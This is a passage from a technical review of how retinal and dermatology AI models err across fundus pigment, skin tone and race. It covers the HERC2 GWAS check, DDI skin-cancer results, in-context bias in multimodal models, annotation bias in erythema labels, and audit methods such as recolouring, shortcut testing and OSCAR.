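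None of this is good reason to believe that the A allele itself causes AMD. Guenther and colleagues suggest that a GWAS can check the quality of any method of diagnosing AMD. If the method is good, the GWAS should find the strong signals at *CFH* and *ARMS2/HTRA1*. An unexpected signal at a pigment gene is a warning sign.

Such errors can spread to other research. The researchers planned to return their classifications to UK Biobank for others to use, and the archive lists a return from the study dated April 2021. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis for early age-related macular degeneration highlights novel loci* also used an automated classifier on UK Biobank photographs from 70,349 people. Researchers who treat automated classifications as diagnoses risk finding genes associated with the classifier's errors rather than with the disease.

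### Current AMD models

No published study appears to have tested a current AMD model against the *HERC2* variant in this way. The nearest evidence comes from comparing errors between racial groups. In *OphMAE*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on OCT scans and flat retinal images derived from OCT, using data from 32,765 patients at the University of Florida. On other patients from the same centre, the model detected AMD with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.964 for RETFound, an earlier foundation model for retinal images.

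The false-positive rate for AMD in non-Hispanic Black patients was about a third of the rate in non-Hispanic white patients, with a ratio of 0.35 for OphMAE and 0.32 for RETFound. For glaucoma, which is more common in Black than in white Americans, the ratios were 1.72 and 1.84. False positives for AMD also varied more than fourfold between age groups. In each case, the group with more disease had more false positives, as expected from the base-rate argument.

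However, the models may not have used race. If the Black patients were younger on average, they would have had fewer age-related changes for a model to misclassify as AMD. More white patients may also have had a few drusen without a recorded diagnosis, and they would count as false positives if a model classified them as having AMD. The published comparison covers age, sex and race one at a time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

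Chang and colleagues chose the false-positive rate as their main fairness measure because they intend the model for screening. A low rate spares Black patients unnecessary referrals, but it may come with more missed cases, as it did for dark fundi in the worked example. The rate of missed AMD in each group matters just as much for screening.

The racial difference is in the opposite direction to the *HERC2* result, in which darker-eyed people had more false positives. The two are compatible because Guenther and colleagues compared Europeans with one another, using colour photographs, which were darker in people with darker eyes. The Florida study compared racial groups that differ in many ways besides pigment, and it used OCT, which depends less on background colour. Neither result is enough to predict how a model that reads colour photographs would perform in Black patients.

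UK Biobank has fundus photographs, OCT scans and genetic data from the same people, so researchers could repeat the *HERC2* test on a current model. About 2,500 people in Guenther and colleagues' genetic analysis should have two A alleles. An ophthalmologist could grade the photographs and OCT scans of several hundred people from each *HERC2* group without knowing their genotypes. The error rates would then no longer depend on a trend fitted to about 70 people with two A alleles.

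## Skin tone in models that diagnose skin disease

Almost every photograph of a skin disease shows the colour of the patient's skin, so researchers can sort the photographs and directly compare a model's errors across skin tones. Skin tone can affect these models in four ways, only some of which involve a shortcut.

| Cause | What the model learns | Is skin tone a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images show dark skin | Too little about how disease looks on dark skin | No |
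| One diagnosis appears mostly on one skin tone | Skin tone predicts the diagnosis | Yes |
| A sign looks different on dark skin | Mainly how the sign looks on light skin | No |
| Annotators label the same sign differently on dark skin | The annotators' habits | Sometimes |

The last row can involve either a shortcut or a mistaken rule about the sign itself. If annotators often overlook redness on dark skin, a model could reproduce their labels with a shortcut, lowering its estimate of redness whenever the skin is dark. It could also learn the mistaken rule that faint redness doesn't count. Hiding skin tone from the model helps only against the shortcut, because it can't teach the model what eczema looks like on dark skin.

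### Few images of dark skin

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public collections containing 1,135,082 images. They estimated that the two darkest skin types, Fitzpatrick V and VI, appear in 5.8 per cent of the images, while people with these skin types make 43.8 per cent of visits to dermatologists worldwide. Very few images had a recorded skin type, so the researchers trained software to infer it. The software's errors could shift the 5.8 per cent figure, but they are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The collections gained more than a million images between 2017 and 2025, yet the range of diseases they show on dark skin hardly grew.

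The best-known test of the consequences uses the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset from Stanford's clinics. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) described a first version with 440 photographs of 390 patients, in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II) that had the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave 207 images of dark skin with 48 cancers and 208 images of light skin with 49, so a different mix of diseases cannot easily explain a difference in performance.

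The researchers tested three models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

| Model | AUROC in original tests | AUROC, light skin | AUROC, dark skin | Cancers detected, light skin | Cancers detected, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | – | – |

The third model detected only 4 per cent of all the cancers at its usual cut-off, too few to compare the groups.

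All three models did worse on dark skin, but even on light skin they fell far short of their original results. DDI contains only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy, and many of the diseases are uncommon. When the researchers left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUROC gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but the other two models still did worse on dark skin. ModelDerm had trained on white and Asian patients, and the others mostly on white patients. More varied training data may help, though three models are weak evidence.

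*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that further training on DDI images closed the gap in model performance between light and dark skin. This suggests that a lack of data caused much of the gap. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, perhaps because some signs are harder to see on dark skin or because they had less practice recognizing them.

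More recent work reports a smaller gap. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* puts the average AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases affect accuracy more than skin tone does. They used four existing image models to compute features from photographs, then trained a simple classifier on those features. With a model specialised in skin cancer, balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) was 0.62 on familiar kinds of lesion and 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as rashes and infections. On the 656 images in the final DDI dataset, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18. The worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

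That test was too small to measure the effect of skin tone, with only 55 to 77 images per group. If a quarter of the images were malignant, a model that worked equally well on all three groups would still show an average gap of about 0.12 between the best and worst by chance. The comparison with unfamiliar diseases is also uneven, because the DDI task had two possible answers and the other task had seven. Still, a fall from 0.62 to 0.21 is hard to dismiss. If a clinic's dark-skinned patients mostly have eczema or fungal infections, a model could fail there for reasons that have little to do with skin tone.

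Balancing the training data may not equalise accuracy either. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) studied sex and age rather than skin tone, but its design isolates the effect of imbalance. The researchers used 35,884 lesions from the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images, to build training sets with seven ratios of male to female patients, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. An ordinary model did better on men after training on mostly male patients, and about equally well on both sexes after training on balanced or mostly female sets. For age, models did best on younger patients whichever age group dominated the training data. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences may be noise. If skin tone behaves like age, more images of dark skin would not be enough to close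 the gap.

### The skin around a lesion

Skin tone becomes a shortcut when it predicts the diagnosis. According to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026), the ISIC archive has few images of skin types V and VI, particularly of malignant lesions. Training on such a collection can reward a model for treating dark skin as a sign that a lesion is harmless, by the base-rate argument in the previous section.

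In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) tested whether a melanoma model relies on the skin around a lesion. They used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images, mostly of light skin, taken through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier for examining skin). They trained an ordinary model on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions, then computed which pixels most influenced its decisions. They used those pixels to estimate each lesion's outline and repainted everything outside it with an artificial skin texture in one of several tones. They then trained a second model, CAMEO, on both the original and repainted images.

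| Test | Ordinary model | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 342 ordinary test images | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Diagnosis changes when the background is repainted (150 lesions, six tones) | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy on 100 real images of dark skin | 64% | 66% |

The ordinary model responded to the background. Darkening only the skin around one harmless lesion raised the model's predicted probability of melanoma from 46 to 90 per cent. A "dark skin means harmless" rule would have lowered it, so the model may have been reacting to unfamiliar surroundings instead.

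The fall from 19.8 to 5.4 per cent probably overstates the improvement. The estimated outlines matched dermatologists' outlines poorly, with an average overlap of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match, so some repainting must have covered part of a lesion or left a ring of the original skin. CAMEO's training included such composites and the ordinary model's did not, which may explain part of the difference. Attia and Mukherjee also trained a model on random backgrounds that did not imitate skin, and its accuracy on repainted images was about the same (81.6 per cent, compared with 81.0 for CAMEO). The training therefore seems to reduce reliance on surroundings in general.

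On real dark skin, CAMEO got only two more images right out of 100. A third model, trained on all 6,998 available images without balancing the diagnoses, scored 82 per cent on the dark-skin images, although it was the least accurate on the ordinary test images. Stable answers on repainted images are evidently a poor guide to accuracy on dark-skinned patients. One likely reason is that repainting leaves the lesion unchanged, but lesions may look different on dark skin.

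Attia and Mukherjee argue that 37 of the 100 images differ too much from the training data to be a fair test. On the other 63, CAMEO scored 79.4 per cent and the ordinary model scored 81.0 per cent. But a clinic could not turn away the patients in those 37 images, and CAMEO got only about 16 of the 37 right.

### Examples in the prompt

Large multimodal models are general-purpose models that accept text and images together. Including a few labelled photographs in the prompt before asking about a new one changes the model's answers without retraining it. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) studied this using 415 DDI images of light and dark skin. They set aside 311 as possible examples and tested the models on the other 104.

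When most of the malignant examples in the prompt came from one skin-tone group, the models called more lesions in that group malignant. The difference reached about 30 percentage points in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model can therefore pick up a skin-tone shortcut from a prompt alone.

Xu and colleagues then removed that cue by giving both groups the same share of malignant examples. Without examples, GPT-4o had performed about equally well on light and dark skin. With examples, its F1 score rose on dark skin and fell on light skin, regardless of the skin tone in the examples. F1 combines the share of cancers a model detects with the share of its "malignant" answers that are correct.

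A model can raise its F1 score by calling more lesions malignant, even if it recognises cancer no better. When a quarter of lesions are malignant, as here, a model that guesses at random scores 0.22 if it calls a fifth of lesions malignant and 0.33 if it calls half malignant. With balanced examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin than on light, so a higher F1 score does not necessarily mean that it recognised cancer better. The test set also had only 13 cancers in each group, so detecting one more would raise the percentage detected by almost 8 points.

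Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for the cause. Their method needs access to a model's internal features, which GPT-4o does not allow, so they used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model whose performance also improved on dark skin and worsened on light skin when it was given examples.

The researchers started with about 20,000 common English words and added dermatological terms. A separate model scored how well each word matched each photograph. For each word, the researchers then found the direction in OpenFlamingo's features that best predicted those scores, and calculated how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant".

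"Tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the most influential terms, but the photographs that matched them best showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so ink is a sign that a doctor was worried. Ink raised the predicted probability of cancer on both light and dark skin when the prompt had no examples, but only on dark skin when it included them. Janizek and colleagues confirmed this by adding blue and purple marks to computer-generated pictures of skin.

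However, ink does not explain the change in performance. Every lesion in DDI had a biopsy, so ink should be a poor guide to which were malignant, and ignoring it should have improved performance on light skin. The experiment is better evidence that a prompt can change which shortcuts a model uses, and that the change can differ by skin tone.

The direction of the gap also varies between tests. For melanoma, the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a small study in which GPT-4o was 71 per cent accurate on skin types I and II and 42 per cent accurate on types V and VI. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested the newer model on 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. They found no significant differences in F1 and describe the model's performance as broadly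 consistent. But combining their groups shows a large difference for dermatoscope images, based on counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Skin-tone groups | Malignant lesions detected | Benign lesions recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two darkest | 70 of 86 (81%) | 49 of 98 (50%) | 65% |
| Three lightest | 60 of 144 (42%) | 78 of 132 (59%) | 50% |

The difference in detection is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 missed most malignant lesions on lighter skin, where its overall accuracy was no better than random guessing. Comparing F1 scores across five small groups hid this.

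### The limits of skin-tone scales

These comparisons all depend on how researchers classify skin. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes doubts about the validity and repeatability of the Fitzpatrick scale as a measure of skin tone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) points out that the scale also distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. A result for "types V and VI" can therefore combine people whose skin differs considerably.

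The newer Monk scale has ten tones, although critics say its range is still limited and its colours vary in print. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, used it to label more than 42,000 images and trained a model to assign the tones automatically. The model came within one step of the label about 90 per cent of the time. That margin can cover three of the ten tones, so the model is accurate enough to describe a large collection but not to classify one patient precisely. Earlier methods did no better than guessing on everyday photographs.

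Researchers can also calculate skin tone from the colour of the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses the lightness (L) and blue-yellow (*b*) values of the CIELAB colour system:

```
ITA = arctan[ (L - 50) / b ], in degrees
```

A higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. A patch of skin with *L* = 65 and *b* = 15 has an ITA of 45 degrees, within the usual range for light skin. If half as much light reaches the camera, *L* falls to about 48 and *b* to about 12, and the ITA drops to −8 degrees, within the range for brown skin. Attia and Mukherjee had a similar problem when they tried to group HAM10000 images by ITA. They abandoned the comparison because many of the "dark" images were dark from shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

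### Redness that annotators do not record

Erythema is redness of the skin, usually from inflammation. Melanin can mask the red, so on dark skin erythema often looks purple, brown or grey. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether annotators record erythema as often on dark skin as on light. The study used SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 photographs annotated for 48 visible signs. Removing near-duplicates left 2,217 photographs, including 1,176 of light skin (types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI).

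For each sign, the researchers fitted this equation to the photographs of light and dark skin:

```
log odds of the label = baseline for the disease + β × (1 if dark skin, 0 if light)
odds ratio = e^β
```

Each disease has its own baseline, so the odds ratio compares dark skin with light skin in photographs of the same disease. For erythema (redness) it was 0.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23). If annotators recorded redness in half the photographs of a disease on light skin, they would record it in about 15 per cent of those on dark skin. They recorded dark patches (hyperpigmentation) and pale patches (hypopigmentation) more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Two signs that don't depend on colour, papules (small bumps) and scale, showed no clear difference. A second set of skin-type labels gave a similar odds ratio for erythema, 0.14.

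Li and colleagues then trained a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the visible signs and then uses them to classify the disease. Doctors can inspect the predicted signs and correct any that look wrong. Although the researchers never gave the model anyone's skin type, its odds ratio for erythema was 0.25 (0.17 to 0.32) on photographs it had not trained on, so it had learned most of the annotators' pattern. The effect may be weaker than in the annotations partly because the model predicts probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. When the researchers converted the probabilities to yes or no, the odds ratio fell to 0.17, the same as in the annotations.

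The model must have picked up the pattern from the photographs, but the experiment does not show how. It may have used skin colour as a shortcut or responded to redness that was fainter on dark skin.

The labels themselves cannot show whether the annotators were wrong. In the following invented example, two different explanations produce the same labels.

| Photographs | Redness present | Share of redness that annotators notice | Labelled as red |
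|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Dark skin, if annotators miss redness | 60% | 28% | 17% |
| Dark skin, if redness is rarer | 19% | 90% | 17% |

Both versions give an odds ratio of about 0.17. Missed redness is the more plausible explanation, because doctors know that redness is harder to see on dark skin. But photographs of the same disease can differ in stage, treatment or part of the body, so a real difference could contribute. The extra hyperpigmentation is more likely to be partly real, since dark patches after inflammation are more common in people with darker skin. Forcing the labels to be equally frequent in both groups could then erase a true difference.

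Li and colleagues used captions that dermatologists had checked to test whether annotators missed more redness on dark skin. If annotators had, then among photographs labelled "no erythema", the captions should mention redness more often for dark skin than for lighter skin. They did not (odds ratio 0.93), but the interval, 0.16 to 1.81, is too wide to rule out a difference. The dermatologists had also seen only the photographs, so they may have missed the same redness. Settling the question would require other evidence, such as in-person examinations.

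Software for finding labelling errors did not help either. The researchers tested three such methods on 643 photographs labelled "no erythema", 188 of which had a caption mentioning redness. A baseline that used only how often each disease had an erythema label, and not the photograph, picked out those 188 with an AUROC of 0.72. The three methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The baseline may have had an advantage, because dermatologists might mention redness when they expect it in a disease. But two of the methods also have a weakness. They flag labels that differ from the model's predictions, and this model had learned the annotators' pattern.

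One of these methods could make the labels worse. It flagged "erythema present" labels as suspect three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "erythema absent" labels only about half as often on dark skin. Anyone who accepted its suggestions would tend to remove erythema (redness) labels from photographs of dark skin.

### Where skin differs from the retina

Drusen look pale in every eye, though they are harder to see against some backgrounds. Skin redness, or erythema, can look pink on one patient and purple or grey on another. Dermatologists therefore have to consider skin tone when they interpret it, and the British Association of Dermatologists published guidance on this in 2021. They can see a patient's skin tone unaided, whereas an eye doctor needs an instrument to see the colour of the fundus.

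Some dermatology models should not ignore skin tone. A model that grades eczema, for example, may need to treat the same purple patch as inflammation on dark skin and as a possible bruise on light skin. Removing all information about skin tone from this model could make it worse at detecting inflammation on dark skin, which doctors already tend to underestimate. A melanoma model, by contrast, should give the same answer when an image is edited to change only the color of the skin around a lesion.

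## Detecting and reducing reliance on pigment or race

A model can make more mistakes on dark fundi because it relies on pigment, because the photographs are underexposed, or because the dark-eyed patients differ in age or disease. The simplest tests can detect unequal errors but not their cause. Stronger tests involve changing the image or the model and checking whether the errors change too.

### Accuracy by group

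An auditor can compare a model's performance across racial groups using only the model's output, a trusted diagnosis and a recorded race for each patient. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for 133 models, 117 for findings on chest X-rays, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. Each model was a simple classifier built on the features of a public image network. Each used one cut-off for all patients, set to detect 80 per cent of cases in a validation set.

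Two American hospitals in the study recorded race. Ranking accuracy, measured by AUROC, did not differ significantly between racial groups at either hospital for any of the 117 X-ray models. However, false-positive rates differed in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the typical model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

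Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical false-positive rate was 13 per cent for Hispanic patients and 28 per cent for white patients, but the models detected 50 per cent of findings in Hispanic patients and 70 per cent in white patients.

This invented example shows how one cut-off can produce this pattern. In each group, diseased eyes score 2 points higher than healthy eyes on average, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores are half a point lower than group A's on average, for both healthy and diseased eyes.

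| Group | Average score, healthy | Average score, diseased | AUROC | Cut-off | Disease detected | Healthy eyes wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 69% | 7% |
| B, lower cut-off | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% |

The model ranks eyes equally well in both groups, but at the shared cut-off it misses almost twice as much disease in group B.

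The X-ray results hardly depended on which network supplied the features. Even an untrained network with random settings gave a racial gap of about 9 false positives per 100, much the same as the trained networks. The gap must therefore come largely from the classifiers and the patients they were trained and tested on. Lotfinia and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Their retinal data are less informative. The eight glaucoma models analysed scanning laser images, not colour fundus photographs, from 2,334 white, 422 Black and 244 Asian test patients. No measure differed significantly by race. However, an AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.077 to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests, so a model with an AUROC of 0.90 in one group and 0.83 in another could have shown no significant difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that retinal models work equally well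 across racial groups, and it does not concern AMD.

The study also found two ways an audit can produce a false racial gap. When the researchers shuffled race labels among patients, a test that treated every X-ray as independent still found a statistically significant difference in false positives 52 per cent of the time. Keeping each patient's images together reduced this to 5 per cent, so an AMD audit should not treat a patient's two eyes as independent. Pooling data from hospitals with different mixes of patients also created false gaps, with AUROC differing significantly by race in 40 models.

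An audit of retinal-age models shows that the choice of error measure also matters. In *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models*, Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues (2025) adapted RETFound, a general retinal model, to predict age from a colour fundus photograph, an OCT scan or both. They used images from 9,668 UK Biobank participants who reported no illness. The test set contained 3,635 white, 118 Black and 115 Asian participants.

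| Images used | Average error, white | Average error, Black | Average error, Asian | Evidence of an ethnic difference (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 3.41 years | 3.34 years | 3.24 years | 0.032 |
| OCT | 4.37 years | 4.45 years | 4.10 years | Below 0.001 |
| Both | 3.01 years | 3.16 years | 2.75 years | 0.131 |

After correction for six tests, only the OCT difference was significant. This is unexpected if fundus colour is the main problem, since colour shows in the photographs. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that ethnic differences in retinal thickness may be responsible.

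The OCT errors look similar across the groups because the table shows only their size, not their direction. The significance test used predicted age minus actual age, which can be positive or negative. If a model predicted ages four years too high for one group and four years too low for another, both would have an average absolute error of four years, despite the serious bias. The published results do not give the direction for each group. They also do not show that combining the two kinds of image removes bias, because 118 Black and 115 Asian participants are too few to exclude a modest difference.

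### What separate cut-offs would require

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off in each group before retraining a model, but they did not test separate cut-offs. A clinic using separate cut-offs would have to know each patient's group when it ran the model, and would need a rule for people of mixed or unrecorded ethnicity.

It would also need enough confirmed cases to choose each cut-off. If a model detects 80 per cent of disease, the margin of error on that estimate is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 cases, and 4 points with 400. At Wong and colleagues' pooled rate of early AMD in African populations, finding 400 cases would mean examining about 5,600 people. The work might need repeating after a change of camera, because a new camera can shift the scores.

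Even with equal error rates, a referral would be more likely to be correct in the group where AMD is more common. Suppose that AMD affects 5.4 per cent of group A and 2.4 per cent of group B, as in white and Black MESA participants, and that separate cut-offs give both groups the example's sensitivity of 84 per cent and false-positive rate of 16 per cent. Then 23 per cent of referred people in group A would have AMD, but only 12 per cent in group B. Chang and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures in their retinal model, where AUROC was nearly equal across racial groups but the share of positive AMD results that were correct was not.

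*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a model cannot in general have both equal error rates and equally accurate probabilities in every group. Among the paper's chest X-ray models for detecting healthy patients, those with more equal error rates across racial groups tended to give probabilities whose accuracy differed more between those groups. A clinic therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more for its purpose.

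### Accuracy across a pigment scale

Comparing average errors across racial groups can hide errors that affect only the darkest fundi. An auditor can use the retinal pigment score (RPS), which is computed from the photograph itself, to check how errors vary with pigment within each group.

A method that Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed for age would also work for pigment. It fits one curve to patients who have the disease and another to those who do not:

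```
log odds that the model reports disease = c + s × pigment score
```

The slope *s* measures how detection changes with pigment among patients with AMD, and how false positives change with pigment among those without it. If the slope among patients with AMD is −0.3 for each standard deviation of pigment, and the model detects 80 per cent of AMD in fundi with average pigment, it would detect 69 per cent in fundi two standard deviations darker.

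The curve can only rise or fall steadily, so it would not show that a model does badly on both very light and very dark fundi. A plot of errors in narrow bands of pigment would show this.

Excluding poor photographs can also hide errors. Rajesh and colleagues' quality check excluded about 35 per cent of UK Biobank participants. If the excluded photographs are mostly dark, a model can seem to work equally well at every level of pigment because its hardest cases are missing.

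Even a clear trend could come from exposure or age rather than from the model's reliance on pigment. To rule these out, an auditor has to measure them or change only the pigment.

### Predicting race from a model's features

A probe, which tries to predict race from a diagnostic model's internal features, measures encoding rather than reliance.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two models to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. The first model was trained on 10,000 images, in which all but 25 of the images of women showed fluid and all but 25 of the images of men did not. The second was trained on balanced data. The first model was correct for only about a quarter of the patients in its worst group, and the second did much better. Yet a probe predicted sex almost equally well from the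 features of both models, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so its score was little help in identifying which model depended heavily on sex.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* uses a probe to test whether simple changes to chest X-rays reduce how much information about race a model encodes. The researchers trained models on 34,400 X-rays from one hospital after blacking out everything outside the lungs (masking), cropping the image to a box around the lungs, or strengthening local contrast. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,430 X-rays from the same hospital and 51,627 from another.

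| Preparation | Race AUROC, same hospital | Race AUROC, other hospital | Diagnostic AUROC, same hospital | Diagnostic AUROC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

None of the methods made much difference at the hospital that supplied the training images. At the other hospital, masking reduced racial encoding the most, but diagnosis became less accurate. Cropping reduced racial encoding somewhat, with almost no loss of accuracy.

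The paper concludes that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, but the experiment measured whether the model encoded race, not whether it relied on race. The drop in the probe's performance at the second hospital may not mean that cropping removed racial information. The researchers used that hospital's images only for testing, so the probe must have learned from the first hospital's images and may have transferred less well to cropped images from elsewhere. Cropping also slightly increased the average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC at the first hospital (from 0.033 to 0.035) and slightly reduced it at the second (from 0.078 to 0.068). These changes are too small to show a benefit without a significance test.

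*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that look for shortcuts in a model's features. Twelve were tested on artificial data, and three of those reported a shortcut every time, even when the data had no group signal. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to agree eliminated the false alarms. But the toolkit defines a shortcut as information about a patient's group that remains in the features after accounting for the diagnosis. A model can encode this information without using it, so even agreement among the detectors would not prove that a diagnosis depends on race.

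### Recolouring an image

Recolouring tests reliance more directly. An auditor darkens the background of a fundus photograph, leaves the drusen unchanged, and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis changes, the model is responding to something the edit altered.

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a more elaborate version for chest X-rays. Software edits an X-ray so that a race classifier assigns it to a different group. The edit is meant to leave the patient's anatomy and disease unchanged. The researchers check, among other things, whether the classifier detects the intended race and whether the image looks realistic. An edit could pass both checks and still change a sign of disease.

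Realistic edits can change more than intended. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, tested three editing methods on OCT scans from patients with AMD, using a collection of 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes. The edits were meant to change only signs of AMD. Four clinically trained readers then judged whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. With one method, tuned for realism and successful editing, the readers more often thought that the original and edited scans came from different eyes. With the other two methods, they did about as well as on pairs of real scans. Also tuning the methods to preserve the eye's identity reduced realism only slightly.

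An audit that recolours fundus photographs therefore needs to check that the editing hasn't altered the lesions. Graders could score the original and edited photographs in random order, without knowing which were edited. If their drusen grades differed between the two versions, a change in the model's diagnosis would not show that it relies on pigment.

Darkening a photograph uniformly also doesn't reproduce the look of a naturally dark eye. In the earlier example, a darker choroid raised the druse's contrast from 20 to 41 per cent, but multiplying every brightness in the photograph by 0.7 would leave the contrast at 20 per cent. Recolouring can therefore reveal reliance on background colour, but it cannot show how well the model would detect drusen in a dark-eyed patient. The melanoma model trained on repainted skin had the same limitation.

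An auditor can also edit the lesions and keep the background. *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images* (2026) describes software that adds increasingly severe diabetic lesions to a photograph of a healthy eye while largely preserving its vessels, optic disc and macula. With a similar tool for AMD, an auditor could add drusen to light and dark fundi and compare how much the audited model's score rises in each.

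A control edit would also help. If a green tint changes the diagnosis as much as a darker background does, the model probably reacts to unfamiliar colour in general.

### Shortcut testing

Shortcut testing changes the model instead of the image. Brown and colleagues gave a diagnostic model a second task, predicting an attribute such as age from the same internal features. They varied how strongly the model encoded the attribute by rewarding features that helped with this task in some versions and penalising them in others. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded the attribute more strongly also had more unequal errors.

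In the table below, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unequal errors.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original; 3-year age gap between patients with and without fluid | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age gap widened to 11 years | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Ages matched | −0.12 | No |
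| Enlarged heart | Race (Black or white) | Original | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | Original; 19-year age gap | 0.18 | No |

The results for fluid are convincing because the researchers controlled the age gap and the test responded to it as expected. They also show that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years when predicting it. Performance varied by about 1.6 per cent per decade of age in models trained on matched data, but by 47 per cent per decade in those trained on data with the widened age gap.

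The race result is the best evidence in these studies that a diagnostic model can rely on race or something correlated with it. Some versions were at least as accurate as the original model and had more equal errors across groups, so the reliance did little to improve accuracy.

The acne model detected acne less often in older patients, but this did not depend consistently on how strongly it encoded age. Acne may look different in older skin, or the model may have been trained on too few examples. The result was close to significant (p = 0.07), so it does not rule out a weak shortcut.

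Brown and colleagues count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes errors more unequal without considerably improving performance. This definition allows for attributes that affect risk, such as age, but someone has to decide how much improvement is "considerable".

The method requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital could not use it on a commercial product. It can detect a shortcut in a training procedure but does not measure the size of its effect. The results can also be misleading if the retrained versions do not differ enough in how strongly they encode the attribute, or if one group is too small to measure its errors well. For AMD, a developer could use the RPS as the attribute, since the method works with continuous measures.

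### Locating a shortcut

The method that Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues call OSCAR looks for the part of an image that contains a shortcut. It compares three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict a patient attribute such as sex. For each model, software produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced its answer. OSCAR then takes these steps:

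1. It divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their influence.
2. It takes the median rank of each square across all the images.
3. It removes the part of the audited model's and the sex model's rankings that the balanced model's ranking can explain.
4. It correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the audited model departs from the balanced one by using the areas that reveal sex.

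With the heavily skewed X-ray data, the correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The heat maps were diffuse, possibly because information about sex is spread across the chest.

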